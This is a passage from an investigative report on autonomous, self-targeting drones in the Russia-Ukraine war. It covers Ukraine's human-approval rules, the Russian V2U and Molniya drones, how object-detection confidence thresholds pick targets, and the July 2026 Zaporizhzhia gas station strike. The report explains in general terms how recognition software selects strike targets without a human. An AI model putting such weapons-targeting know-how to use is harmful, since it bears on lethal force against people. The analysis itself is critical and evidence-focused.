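The Ukrainian government has since become more open about this work. Mykhailo Fedorov, who moved from the digital transformation ministry to defence and lost that post in mid-July 2026, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently, according to Meduza's summary of New York Times coverage. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* (2026) summarises his 31 July interview with the Times, in which he described weapons that attack targets independently as the next stage of military development. The two statements are consistent if the Crimean flights are trials and large-scale use is still to come.

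Meduza adds that no deaths from these attacks have been reported, but this does not establish that the tests have killed no civilians. A crew without a video link can't see what its drone hit, and checking with a reconnaissance flight is much harder over Crimea than over Bakhmut. Journalists and investigators cannot work freely in Crimea either. Russia has a motive to publicise civilian deaths, so its silence is some evidence that there were none, but Russian investigators would need the right wreckage to tell a self-selecting drone from the many others that Ukraine sends to Crimea.

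The number of attacks also matters, but Meduza does not give it. Even after twenty attacks without a death, the true rate could still be about one in seven. Meduza also does not name the drone, the kind of target or any safeguard, so an outsider cannot tell whether these tests resemble the Hornet's flights or Kokhanovskyy's. No independent body appears to have checked any part of Fedorov's account.

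### What Ukraine's rules require

Ukraine officially maintains that it does not field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. Small Wars Journal adds that Ukraine takes part in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, held under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. In March 2025, CSIS found that fully autonomous warfare was still an aspiration and that human oversight remained "critical in engagement decisions". According to 24 Канал, Kokhanovskyy's experiment remained a single trial because the rules in effect bar software from making the final decision to strike.

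UNITED24 Media reported in August 2026 that the defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception. The same article says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Ukraine appears to have a prohibition without the definitions, exception procedures and weapon tests that usually accompany one.

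The prohibition remains in place, but practice has changed. In June 2026 Fedorov, then defence minister, announced interceptor drones that automate 95 percent of the process of shooting down Russia's Shahed attack drones. He said they had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region and had gone from prototype to the front in less than a year, according to Nasha Niva's *Ukrainian AI Drones Autonomously Shoot Down "Shaheds"* (2026). Automating 95 percent of the process can still leave the decision to fire with a person, since that decision is one short step among many. Days later the ministry described middle-strike drones whose onboard systems take over targeting, and Fedorov then made his statement about Crimea.

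The rule requiring human control is easiest to relax for interceptors, because Shaheds are uncrewed, Ukraine closed its skies to airliners in 2022, and a delay of a few seconds can get people on the ground killed. None of these conditions hold on a highway near Mariupol, so success with interceptors is a poor argument for letting drones select vehicles to attack.

The word "approve" is also ambiguous. An operator can approve a strike on a particular truck seen on live video, or approve an area and a type of target before launch and never see the truck. If the second counts as human approval, then even the drones near Bakhmut had it, because someone chose the area and launched them. Fedorov's departure makes Ukraine's policy harder to predict, because several of his technology advisers left with him and his remarks do not bind his successor.

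### Whether human approval is a luxury

Some Ukrainians regard the debate as a peacetime luxury, UNITED24 Media reports. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, offered some support for this view, telling the outlet that "when facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible" and that international humanitarian law will always clash with that to some extent. Fedorov wants robots and drones to do the fighting whenever possible, because "that is how we save the lives of our soldiers".

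Fedorov's argument is a good one for unmanned weapons but a much weaker one for self-selecting weapons, because a pilot who approves targets from a bunker is already far from the trench. Russia does hunt drone crews, and software that needs less of their attention would let fewer crews do the same work. But a crew can confirm a target over Starlink from far behind the front.

Another argument for autonomous drones is that they are inevitable. Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law, which sells guidance modules, discussed their future in an October 2026 interview with the news site LB.ua. The headline said it was already impossible to stop their development. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukrainian officials blame one for the first documented civilian deaths from such a weapon. This makes it unlikely that both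 sides will keep to a ban. But Ukraine wouldn't necessarily gain by dropping its own rule, which governs only what Ukrainian drones hit.

Those who want to keep human approval cite mistaken strikes, harm to civilians and the lack of anyone to hold responsible for a killing. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, mainly asks for clarity, since states have not agreed on a binding treaty specific to autonomous weapons and use the word "autonomous" in different ways. Her request applies to Ukraine, whose ministry can describe both software that takes over targeting and rules that forbid full autonomy without explaining how the two are compatible.

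Hoskins's more serious objection is that the operator's approval may not be a real check. He calls the idea of a human in the loop "nonsensical", because operators come under systematic pressure to defer to a fast and authoritative machine. Everyone is happy when the operator agrees with the software and it is right, he says, but an operator who disagrees and turns out to be right changes nothing. A refusal does change things for the people in the vehicle, but the pressure he describes is real. Everyone can see that an operator who refuses a valid target has let a truck full of ammunition through, while an operator who wrongly approves a civilian truck may never find out.

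The value of human approval therefore depends on how often operators overrule the software when it is wrong. In the example of the highway with few military trucks, the software flagged 18 military and 8 civilian trucks. An operator who stops half of the civilian strikes and allows all the military ones cuts the share of strikes aimed at civilian trucks from 31 to 18 percent. An operator who stops seven of the eight cuts it to about 5 percent. If the operator always presses "confirm", the share stays at 31 percent, but the army can blame the operator for the wrong strikes. Ukraine could measure how often operators overrule the software by mixing old footage of civilian vehicles into their training flights and counting the refusals.

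If a Hornet's link survives as far as the target grid on eight flights in ten, requiring confirmation wastes two drones in ten. At the Kyiv Independent's price of $5,000 per drone, that is an average of $1,000 per launch. An army that buys drones at that price can probably afford the loss. The cost would rise sharply if Starlink, which Ukraine gets from a single American company, stopped working. Russian forces have already lost almost all access to the service, and they lost it suddenly.

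## The V2U: a Russian drone reported to choose its own targets

By Ukrainian accounts, Russia already has a drone that chooses its own targets, which Ukraine's rules forbid its own drones to do. On 9 June 2025 the HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, published its findings on the V2U, a small propeller-driven loitering munition launched from a catapult. The HUR called its key feature the "ability to autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The HUR first noticed the drone at a public display in Kazan in September 2024 (Long War Journal, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition*). Its first known combat use was in the Sumy region in February 2025. Its manufacturer is unclear.

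### What the wreckage contains

The V2U carries a 2.9 kg warhead and uses a Chinese electric motor and Chinese batteries. The radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, who has inspected several, has put the range at 40 to 60 km and, on another occasion, at 80 km. A petrol version reportedly flies at least 100 km. The onboard computer is an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, a newer model of the Jetson that Ukrainian specialists found in the Lancet.

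The HUR found only one GPS module and concluded that the designers probably no longer relied on satellite navigation. It suggested that the drone compares its camera's view with images stored on a 128-gigabyte drive, much as Ukraine's middle-strike drones do. A laser rangefinder pointing at the ground may help, since a drone can repeatedly measure its height above the ground to trace the terrain's profile and look for a match on a stored map.

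Matching the camera's view to a map can be inaccurate at low altitude, as Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* notes. From 50 m up, a camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip less than 60 m wide, which may contain only wheat and no landmarks to match to the map.

The drones the HUR examined also had a mobile data (LTE) modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian operator. A pilot could therefore use Ukraine's own phone network to watch the drone's video and steer it.

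### Is the "swarm drone" the V2U?

A week before the HUR's announcement, the Institute for the Study of War described a Russian "swarm drone" without naming it. A Ukrainian expert had seen six flying together on 18 May, with wings of different colours so that they could recognise one another. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day on several parts of the front, in test groups of two to six.

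This drone is almost certainly the V2U. The Institute describes a 3 kg warhead, a Jetson computer, a laser rangefinder, a drive of more than 100 gigabytes and a petrol version with a range above 100 km, all of which match the V2U. The dates also fit, as Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* traces the figure of 30 to 50 sorties a day to a post by Beskrestnov on 16 May, and the petrol version to another on 21 May.

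The Institute's unnamed expert is Beskrestnov, whose Telegram channel appears in its footnotes, so the match is not independent confirmation. The launch figure of 30 to 50 a day is his estimate, not the HUR's. At that rate, Russia would have launched 900 to 1,500 V2Us a month, two to four times the roughly 400 Lancets it reportedly launched in September 2025. That would be a lot for a drone still in testing, so the figure may describe a short burst of activity.

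### What the parts prove

The Institute wrote that the drone reportedly detects, classifies and selects targets by itself and needs no operator to authorise the strike. Its source was Defense Express, a Ukrainian outlet whose analysts reasoned from the components. Espreso reported their view that the rangefinder might help the software search for targets and that, judging by the camera, the drone could probably do so from a considerable height. UNITED24 Media's *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control* wrote that the drive "potentially" let the drone select targets without a person. But a good camera, a rangefinder and a large drive would be just as useful to a drone that only navigates by itself.

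The HUR then stated as fact that the drone had this ability. It may have had better grounds, since it held the drives and could have examined the software. Bondar reports that the V2U runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a widely used open-source program for detecting objects in images. But the published accounts of the HUR's findings describe the parts in far more detail than the software, and do not list the kinds of object the software looks for.

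| Claim | What investigators recovered | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|
| It navigates without satellites | Camera, rangefinder, large drive | The drive holds images of the terrain |
| It recognises objects | A computer powerful enough to do so | Which objects, and how reliably |
| Drones in a group coordinate | Wings in different colours | The drones use the colours to recognise one another |
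| No operator can intervene | Later drones with no modem | All current V2Us lack one |
| It selects its own targets | No part that settles the question | Software makes the choice in combat |

The missing modem is the strongest physical evidence of the V2U's autonomy. Mezha's *New version of V2U, now fully AI-powered* reports that in September 2025 Beskrestnov described a third recovered V2U without one and concluded that the drone navigated and attacked autonomously. Bondar dates the change slightly later, contrasting drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 with those from October and November. If these drones have no other radio, nobody can approve, redirect or call off an attack after launch.

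A drone without a link does not have to choose its own target. A crew could give it the position of a warehouse before launch, and it could find the building by comparing the ground below with stored images. A person would still have selected the target. The V2U chooses its own target only if its software looks for a kind of object, such as any truck on a stretch of road.

The best evidence that the V2U chooses its own targets comes from Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. In May 2025 Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us had detected vehicles near a parcel office and people at a nearby market, formed a circle above them and dived. Bondar adds that the group had left a planned route to do this. Drones flying to stored coordinates would not have left their route.

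But the V2Us recovered in that period still carried modems, so a pilot watching the video over the phone network could have seen the vehicles and ordered the attack. The evidence that no pilot was involved comes from later drones, whose targets may have been fixed in advance. Wreckage from one of those later drones beside a vehicle that had only just arrived would be much stronger evidence that software chose the target.

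Beskrestnov's statements do not settle the matter. In June 2026 he said that software that picks a target and decides to attack was still in early combat testing on both sides, according to tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*, but he was speaking mainly about Shahed-type drones. In September he said Russia had moved ahead of Ukraine, and Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) dated Russia's use of AI control on the V2U to "this year". That date fits poorly with the HUR's statement of June 2025. Beskrestnov now advises President Zelensky, so he is no longer an outside observer.

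Bondar's judgement that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system seems reasonable for the drones without modems. The case is weaker for the drones at Velykyi Burluk.

### Its record since

In August 2025 Beskrestnov reported that a reconnaissance version was in use on all fronts. It lands by parachute after its mission, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *New AI-powered reconnaissance drone spotted on battlefield* (2025), and recovered material also referred to a planned courier drone. Beskrestnov thought that Russia was using the early attacks to train the drone's recognition system. The reconnaissance version may help with that training because it can bring back footage, which is lost when an attack drone without a modem destroys itself.

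*Угроза будущего* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Telegraf, reports that a V2U struck an industrial area in Kharkiv on 1 January 2026, with unknown consequences. Beskrestnov said V2Us attacked petrol stations in the city in May 2026. Neither report shows that software chose the targets, because they were stationary and people could have selected them before launch.

By September he said the technology was in serial use on the V2U and on new versions of the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone. He thought Russia could extend it to thousands or even tens of thousands of drones, according to *Russia serially uses AI drones, Ukraine lags in scaling*. McAuliffe cautions in *Lethal algorithms* (2026) that reliable numbers are unavailable and that drones with AI guidance appear to be a small percentage of the millions both sides have used.

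The V2U receives no signals that Ukraine could jam, so Ukraine shoots it down. Beskrestnov called interceptor drones a cheap defence and the only effective one. Censor.NET's *Defence forces shot down Russian V2U UAV equipped with artificial intelligence* describes a Sting interceptor shooting down a V2U and gives the V2U's speed as 60 to 100 km/h. The interceptor has to arrive early, because the V2U can dive almost vertically. No published source gives a hit rate for the V2U or a count of the civilians it has killed.

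### How recognition software settles on a target

Automatic target recognition starts with labelled pictures. Developers draw a box around each object and give it a class, such as "truck" or "tank". Training adjusts the software until its own boxes and labels match theirs. Afterwards it can only use those classes. If "ambulance" is not one of them, the software will either ignore an ambulance or label it as the class it most resembles, probably "truck".

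In flight, a program like YOLOv5 processes a whole video frame at once and produces many candidate boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score is the estimated probability that the box contains an object multiplied by the estimated probability that the object belongs to a given class. For the class "military truck", an army truck might score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and a delivery van 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

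The software then discards every box that scores below the developers' threshold. A threshold of 0.6 leaves only the army truck, while 0.4 also leaves the van. Another rule picks one of the remaining boxes, for example the one with the highest score, and a target lock follows that object until impact. No step requires a person, although developers can make the drone wait for human confirmation. The Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) likewise says that, with Jetson-class computers, removing the person requires no new hardware or software.

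No threshold removes both kinds of error. Suppose a second army truck stands half hidden under a tree and scores 0.42, slightly less than the van. A threshold of 0.6 spares the van but misses this truck, while a threshold of 0.4 catches the truck but also flags the van. Better training can separate the scores, but the enemy tries to make them overlap again. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explained that striped paint puts Russian trucks "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the training images, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026). Developers would need thousands of pictures of striped trucks to retrain the software. If they train it too heavily on one pattern, it may flag a similar logo on a civilian vehicle, an expert named Marijan said in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered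 in ‘zebra’ camouflage*.

Developers can also require the drone to detect the same target in several frames before it attacks. This removes momentary errors caused by glare or blur. It is much less effective when the drone mistakes a van for an army truck, because the van will look like one in the next frame too.

### An invented example

Suppose that a drone has 5 military vehicles and 200 civilian objects in view, including cars, sheds and farm machines. Its software detects 90 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 percent of the civilian objects. These numbers are invented and do not describe the V2U. On average the software will make

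5 × 0.90 = 4.5 true detections and 200 × 0.01 = 2 false ones.

Of the 6.5 detections, 2 are wrong, so if the drone attacked one at random, it would have about a 31 percent chance of striking a civilian object. The false-alarm rate is a tenth of the rate in the earlier highway example, but the share of wrong detections is similar because there are 40 civilian objects for every military vehicle.

The table changes one part of the example at a time.

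| Case | Military vehicles | Civilian objects | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True detections | False detections | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 200 | 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 2 | 31% |
| Almost no civilian objects | 5 | 2 | 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 0.02 | 0.4% |
| Fewer military vehicles | 1 | 200 | 90% | 1% | 0.9 | 2 | 69% |
| Lower threshold | 5 | 200 | 98% | 5% | 4.9 | 10 | 67% |
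| Higher threshold | 5 | 200 | 60% | 0.1% | 3 | 0.2 | 6% |

The same software that was wrong 31 percent of the time is wrong less than once in 200 detections in an emptied strip along the front. Calibre Defence notes that both armies now keep most of their armour away from the front, so the row with a single military vehicle may be closer to actual conditions.

A higher threshold protects civilians but causes drones to miss more military vehicles. An army fighting for survival, or one indifferent to civilian deaths, may not accept that tradeoff. The Molfar Intelligence Institute argues that using large numbers of drones makes up for algorithms with a 25 percent error rate. That is true for missed targets, because another drone may find the truck that the last one missed, but each additional drone also adds more false alarms.

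The example also assumes that the software is looking for military vehicles. Beskrestnov says the classes on Russian drones include vehicles, railway infrastructure and warehouses. If the class is "vehicle", a family car counts as a correct detection, so it would not raise the 1 percent false-alarm rate in the developers' tests. Suppose that 40 of the 200 civilian objects are cars and vans, and that the software detects 90 percent of them, as it does with military vehicles. It would flag 36 civilian vehicles, one or two other civilian objects and 4.5 military vehicles, so about 89 percent of its detections would be civilian.

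Both explanations could account for what happened at Velykyi Burluk. Long War Journal suggested that, if the targets were civilian and the drones found them by themselves, the software may be unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones. Alternatively, its developers may have set it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian troops often drive them. Calibre Defence doubts that software could tell which civilian vehicles troops were using without seeing uniformed soldiers get in. Better training could reduce misidentification, but if the developers chose to target civilian vehicles, the software would be doing what they intended.

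## The Zaporizhzhia gas station strike of July 6, 2026

In the summer of 2026, Ukrainian investigators said they had found a list of the objects that the software in a Russian drone, a Molniya without antennas, looks for. No such list has been published for the V2U. The investigators also said that a drone of the same kind as the Molniya had killed three civilians beside a gas station. If they are right, this is the best-documented killing by a drone that chose its own target. But people had chosen the gas station before launch, so it is hard to say how much the software decided.

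### The morning of 6 July

On the morning of 6 July 2026, Russian drones began attacking gas stations in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine 10 to 20 km from the front line. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's account of a New York Times investigation, reports that one small drone dropped steeply towards a station, hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded. Meduza adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals.

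The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Bubynets tried to run from the approaching drone and died after an ambulance took her to hospital. She was a second-year accounting student who also had a job, Obozrevatel reported. Svirin and Karpii later died of their wounds, according to Censor.NET. On the evening of the strike, the regional emergency service counted two dead, not yet including Karpii, and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy.

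Ivan Fedorov, the head of the regional administration, said that a kamikaze drone had hit the station's grounds and damaged cars there, RBC-Ukraine reported. He did not say in that report how the drone was steered. Russian forces struck a gas station again a few hours later. The city council's secretary said that nearly a hundred attacks on Zaporizhzhia in a week had killed more than ten people, according to Censor.NET. Ukrainian forces shot down 58 drones over the city in a day, including Shaheds, FPV drones and Molniyas, according to the small Ukrainian outlet Irtafax. Because Russia was using several types of drone, linking an explosion to one type requires physical evidence.

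### The Molniya without antennas

The Molniya first appeared at the front in May 2024, according to UNIAN's *Russia has begun using new Molniya-13 attack drones*. It has a plywood fuselage and polystyrene wings, and its materials cost less than $500. The Molniya-2 carries a warhead of up to 10 kg, several times the charge on a common FPV drone. An operator normally steers it by radio using its front camera.

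On 1 July, Russian news sites relayed a post by Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist then advising Ukraine's defence minister. He had reported that a Molniya drone carrying only a camera and a computer, with no control antenna, hit a Ukrainian facility. According to the Russian site Rambler, he thought Russia might have used the V2U to train the drone's software. Life.ru, which receives money from Russia's digital ministry, presented the attack as proof that the defence industry was making drones harder to jam.

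Two days later Beskrestnov wrote that Russian forces had begun using this version en masse in Zaporizhzhia. He warned that "a UAV detector no longer saves you", according to *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026). Portable detectors work by picking up a drone's radio signals, so they can't warn people of a drone that sends none.

The day after the gas station strike, he gave more detail about the drones in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). They had no control channel or satellite navigation, followed a route by matching what the camera saw, and usually ran YOLOv5, the open-source detection program that Bondar had reported on the V2U. He said they had attacked the city and the Dnipro hydroelectric station.

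It is unclear how many Molniyas flew without antennas. Beskrestnov said that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas of all versions a month, nearly 14 times the 2,200 that Russia reportedly launched in September 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected—so Ukraine shot it down* (2026) put launches in the Zaporizhzhia direction at up to 10 a day, or about 300 a month. If both figures were right, one of the most heavily attacked parts of the front would account for only 1 percent of the total, so at least one is probably wrong. Neither figure is broken down by whether the drones had antennas.

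Euromaidan Press also reported the first confirmed interception of the autonomous version, over Zaporizhzhia. Beskrestnov said the downed drone had a separate circuit that would blow it up if someone opened its top cover. Preliminary Ukrainian assessments named Russia's 50th Varyag brigade as the main operator, alongside Rubicon, a unit that tests new drones.

### What the investigators found

The New York Times investigation, published on 24 August, relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined debris from the fatal drone and from other Molniyas that had hit the city. Officials showed the reporters two drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed an NVIDIA Jetson Orin in each. NVIDIA confirmed from the photographs that both were its products.

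| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antennas | No pilot could steer the drone by radio | The drone could have flown to a fixed point or trailed a cable |
| No radio signals from the group | No pilot received video by radio | Whether the detectors covered every band and type of signal |
| Jetson Orin computer | The drone could run recognition software | The computer may only have navigated |
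| Terrain images in unencrypted memory | The drone could follow a route by camera | Who chose the object at the end of the route |
| Code listing kinds of target | The software could find a target itself | Whether it had done so before the drone hit the wall |

The drone is unlikely to have been guided by fiber-optic cable, although this would also fit the first two findings, since a fiber-optic drone has no antenna and sends no radio signal. Euromaidan Press reported in July that Russia was testing a fiber-optic Molniya, and Zaporizhzhia is close enough to the front for a cable to reach. But such a drone carries a spool of cable, which investigators would be unlikely to miss, and Beskrestnov found only a camera and a computer.

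Radio silence is weaker evidence than missing antennas that a drone has no pilot, because a detector can miss a piloted drone's signal. The newer Molniya-13 sends its video digitally, and UNIAN cites the Ukrainian military as saying that equipment for intercepting analogue video cannot detect it.

Rzeczpospolita notes that missing antennas do not prove that software chose the target either, a problem that also arose with the V2U. The code is stronger evidence because, according to the Ukrainian experts, it showed that developers had trained the software to recognise and attack particular objects, including propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the result as a preprogrammed tool that its developers had trained in virtual reality to follow specific objects.

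Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the NVIDIA module the "best evidence" that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI. That is a reasonable claim about experiments, but the Lancet also carried an NVIDIA computer, and an operator chose its targets. The list of objects stored on the module is better evidence of who chose the target than the module itself.

### How far the evidence reaches

Meduza notes that the wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. The case that it was autonomous depends on its resemblance to the drones that investigators could open. Meduza describes those as unexploded drones from the same attack, while Rzeczpospolita says they came from earlier attacks. The inference is strong if they belonged to the same group of six, but weaker if Russian crews launched them days or weeks earlier, because Russia was also flying ordinary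 Molniyas at the city.

The same doubt applies to the unencrypted memory. A working computer is more likely to have come from an unexploded drone than from one that blew up against a wall. The Czech news channel ČT24 wrote that the fatal drone had survived in unexpectedly good condition, but this is hard to reconcile with an explosion that killed three people. The channel probably treated two wrecks as one.

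Nearly everything known about the drones' software comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians and in seeing tighter controls on chip exports. NVIDIA could confirm what the part was but not what it did in flight. No published account mentions an outside laboratory that has read the code. Ukraine could give independent specialists a copy of the memory and a record of which wreck it came from and when.

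The Ukrainian account is still credible. Beskrestnov had described Molniyas with a camera, a computer and no antenna days before the deaths at the gas station, so the claim was not invented to explain them. Very likely nobody was steering the fatal drone, but it is less certain whether its software had already chosen a target.

### Who decided what

Russia was already attacking gas stations systematically. Russian drones had targeted more than 150 of them in two months, according to a report in the French newspaper Le Monde cited by the Ukrainian broadcaster TSN. On 3 July a drone in Sumy hit a station that an earlier strike had put out of action, where workers were still on site. Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, reported that a 45-year-old man died of his burns.

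Russian commanders chose gas stations as targets, and developers decided which objects the drone should recognise. A crew then programmed a flight to one station. At 100 km/h, a drone needs about nine minutes to fly 15 km, so the crew's last decision came at least several minutes before the explosion. The crew could not know who would be at the station by then, and without a link to the drone it could not call off the attack.

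On arrival, the software was supposed to choose the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks. The drone never reached the tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building.

A drone that flies exactly along its line of sight to a tank cannot hit a building on the way, because the building would hide the tank. So there are two main possibilities. The drone may have seen the tanks and then drifted off the line, for example because of wind or a slow turn, or it may not have seen them yet and was still flying towards a stored position. In the first case, the software had chosen a target. In the second, it was only navigating to a place people had chosen, and the deaths have much less to do with automatic target recognition.

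The steep drop towards the station fits the first explanation somewhat better, since a drone that is still searching would normally stay high. But the crew could have programmed a dive at the end of the route. The explosion probably destroyed any record of what the software had detected.

Even if the software chose the tanks, its choice was narrow. The attack would count as self-selecting, but the Pentagon might still call the weapon semi-autonomous if the crew had selected the propane tanks at one named gas station as a specific group of targets. This would depend on whether the crew knew the tanks were there and on what else the drone would have attacked if it had not found them.

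The drone more clearly counts as an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross's definition, since a match with a target profile would have triggered the strike. A user who sends the drone to a station may know which tanks are there but not which one it will hit or who will be standing next to it.

### Was it an unintended engagement?

The gas station strike was mostly an intended attack, though the last stretch of the flight failed. The crew sent an armed drone to a place where civilians buy fuel, on a morning when it could expect people to be there. Developers had trained the software to find fuel tanks, and investigators think it was searching for them. If the software chose a target, its choice matched what the operators wanted.

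Better software would not have protected the people at the station. A Molniya that cleared the building might have set off a propane tank close to them and killed more. By contrast, when a drone mistakes a van for an army truck, more accurate recognition saves the people in the van.

The strike could be called unintended. Nobody chose the wall, and the crew may have wanted to burn fuel rather than kill customers. Soldiers also use gas stations. Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands Ukraine's 422nd unmanned systems regiment, told reporters that he had banned his soldiers from meeting at stations near the front about six weeks earlier, according to TSN. A Russian commander could argue that such stations supply the army, which would make the three civilians unintended victims of an attack on military logistics. The Pentagon's definition of unintended engagements covers some such cases because it includes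 excessive collateral damage.

The argument about soldiers is weak because no account places any at this station, and Ivan Fedorov said all nine of the wounded were civilians. Even if the fuel had been a legitimate target, the attackers had a duty to take precautions for people nearby, and a crew that could neither see the station nor stop the drone had given up the most obvious ones. A commander who accepts those conditions cannot easily say that he did not intend the deaths. The point about the wall is stronger, but it describes a miss during a deliberate attack on a civilian site.

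The strike is therefore weak evidence that self-selecting drones attack things their operators want to spare, and better evidence that Russia tested unfinished flight software over a city. One drone could not get past a building, and others did not explode. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the air defence of Zaporizhzhia, told the New York Times that the Russians were training the technology and would correct its errors.

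A pilot with a working link might have seen Bubynets running and turned away, or he might have flown around the building and hit the tanks. Russia has repeatedly struck gas stations, so it is hard to assume he would have turned away.

### Which case was first

ČT24 quotes Bondar as saying that the attack "would be" the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system caused civilian casualties. Rzeczpospolita also reports her judgement as conditional on the findings holding up, but The Insider omits the condition and says that she called it the first documented instance. Her claim is narrower than many of the headlines because it does not cover soldiers, Ukrainian drones or other wars.

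Other outlets widened it, and each wider version has more possible counterexamples.

| Claim | Source | Earlier case that could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| First documented civilian casualties from a Russian drone with such a system | Bondar, if the findings are confirmed | Velykyi Burluk, 2025, if software chose the targets and anyone was hurt |
| First deaths that Russia has caused without a human in the loop | Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), on what experts believe | Any soldier killed by a V2U that chose its own target |
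| First case in which AI in a drone killed people | ČT24 | Bakhmut, 2024, and Libya, 2020 |

In the Bakhmut test, according to a Ukrainian drone maker, ten quadcopters attacked everything they found in an area. In June, ten weeks before the New York Times investigation, Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) called this, "if true", the most concrete confirmation yet that a machine had killed someone autonomously. The victims were soldiers and the drones were Ukrainian, so the test does not conflict with Bondar's claim, but it does conflict with the broadest versions of it in the press.

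The oldest well-known candidate is from Libya. In March 2020, the Tripoli government's forces drove back commander Khalifa Haftar's army with weapons that included the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that can carry an explosive charge into its target. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that drones had hunted down Haftar's retreating convoys. The panel listed the Kargu-2 as an example of a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

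Many news outlets took this to mean that an autonomous drone had killed people for the first time. The panel did not describe a specific attack in which a Kargu-2 picked its own target, or identify anyone a Kargu-2 had killed. Crewed and remotely piloted weapons were also hitting the same convoys. STM, the Turkish company that makes the Kargu-2, said the drone attacks only when an operator gives the order.

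The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is better than that from Libya or Bakhmut. The victims have names, investigators recovered drones of the same type, and Ukrainian experts say they read the code. The public evidence from Libya is mainly what the weapon was able to do, and the evidence from Bakhmut is the word of a manufacturer with a product to promote. Bondar's claim is therefore reasonable in its conditional form. Any claim about the first person killed by an autonomous weapon depends on cases that nobody has been able to check, and on whether the definition includes some much older homing weapons.

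The OECD's database of AI incidents also includes the strike. *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), the OECD's summary, calls it "one of the first confirmed cases" of lethal force without real-time human oversight. An AI system wrote the summary from press coverage, so it is not independent confirmation. The summary also says that the drone struck the gas station, which contradicts the more detailed accounts of the building. Most of the coverage in other languages is based on the same New York Times article.

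### Responses and later strikes

Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the incident when Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* appeared in August. According to Radio Svoboda, they generally maintain that the Russian army does not deliberately strike civilian infrastructure. If a crew sent a drone to a gas station with software trained to find propane tanks, that would be strong evidence against their claim.

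After the attack, Ukrainian law enforcement opened a criminal case for violating the laws and customs of war, combined with intentional killing, Interfax reported. The claims about the drone's software became public weeks later. Gizmodo mentions the common worry that autonomous weapons make it difficult to hold anyone responsible, but the claims would not necessarily make this case harder to prosecute. Investigators would need to identify the people who ordered the attack and programmed the route, as they would for a cruise missile.

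Gizmodo also quotes a joint statement in which Amnesty International and Access Now, a digital rights group, object to the military use of large language models to generate and rank targets. The Molniya reportedly uses a small image-detection program, so most of the statement is about a different technology.

NVIDIA said that it does not sell the Jetson in Russia, designed the Jetson Orin for students, developers and startups, and cannot track products after selling them. The circuit board in the photographs carried a "Made in China" stamp. On 12 August, Ukraine's military intelligence had reported the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The Insider notes that the module dated from March 2025, long after Western countries had restricted such exports to Russia.

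Residents of Zaporizhzhia have tried to make the tanks harder to recognise by setting up plastic sheets around them at odd angles. This could work for the same reason that striped paint on trucks might. But nobody outside Russia seems to know what the drone does when it finds no tank. If it gives up or crashes on the spot, the sheets may save the station without protecting the people near it. If it looks for the next class on its list, the sheets may redirect it to another target.

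On 9 July a drone hit another gas station in Zaporizhzhia, killing one person, injuring three, and setting cars and the building on fire, according to the Ukrainian outlet Slovo i Dilo, which did not say how the drone was steered. The Associated Press article *A Russian strike on Ukraine kills 2 and wounds 48* reports that a glide bomb attack on the city in November killed two civilians and wounded 48. It also gives a United Nations count of close to 18,000 Ukrainian civilians killed since February 2022.

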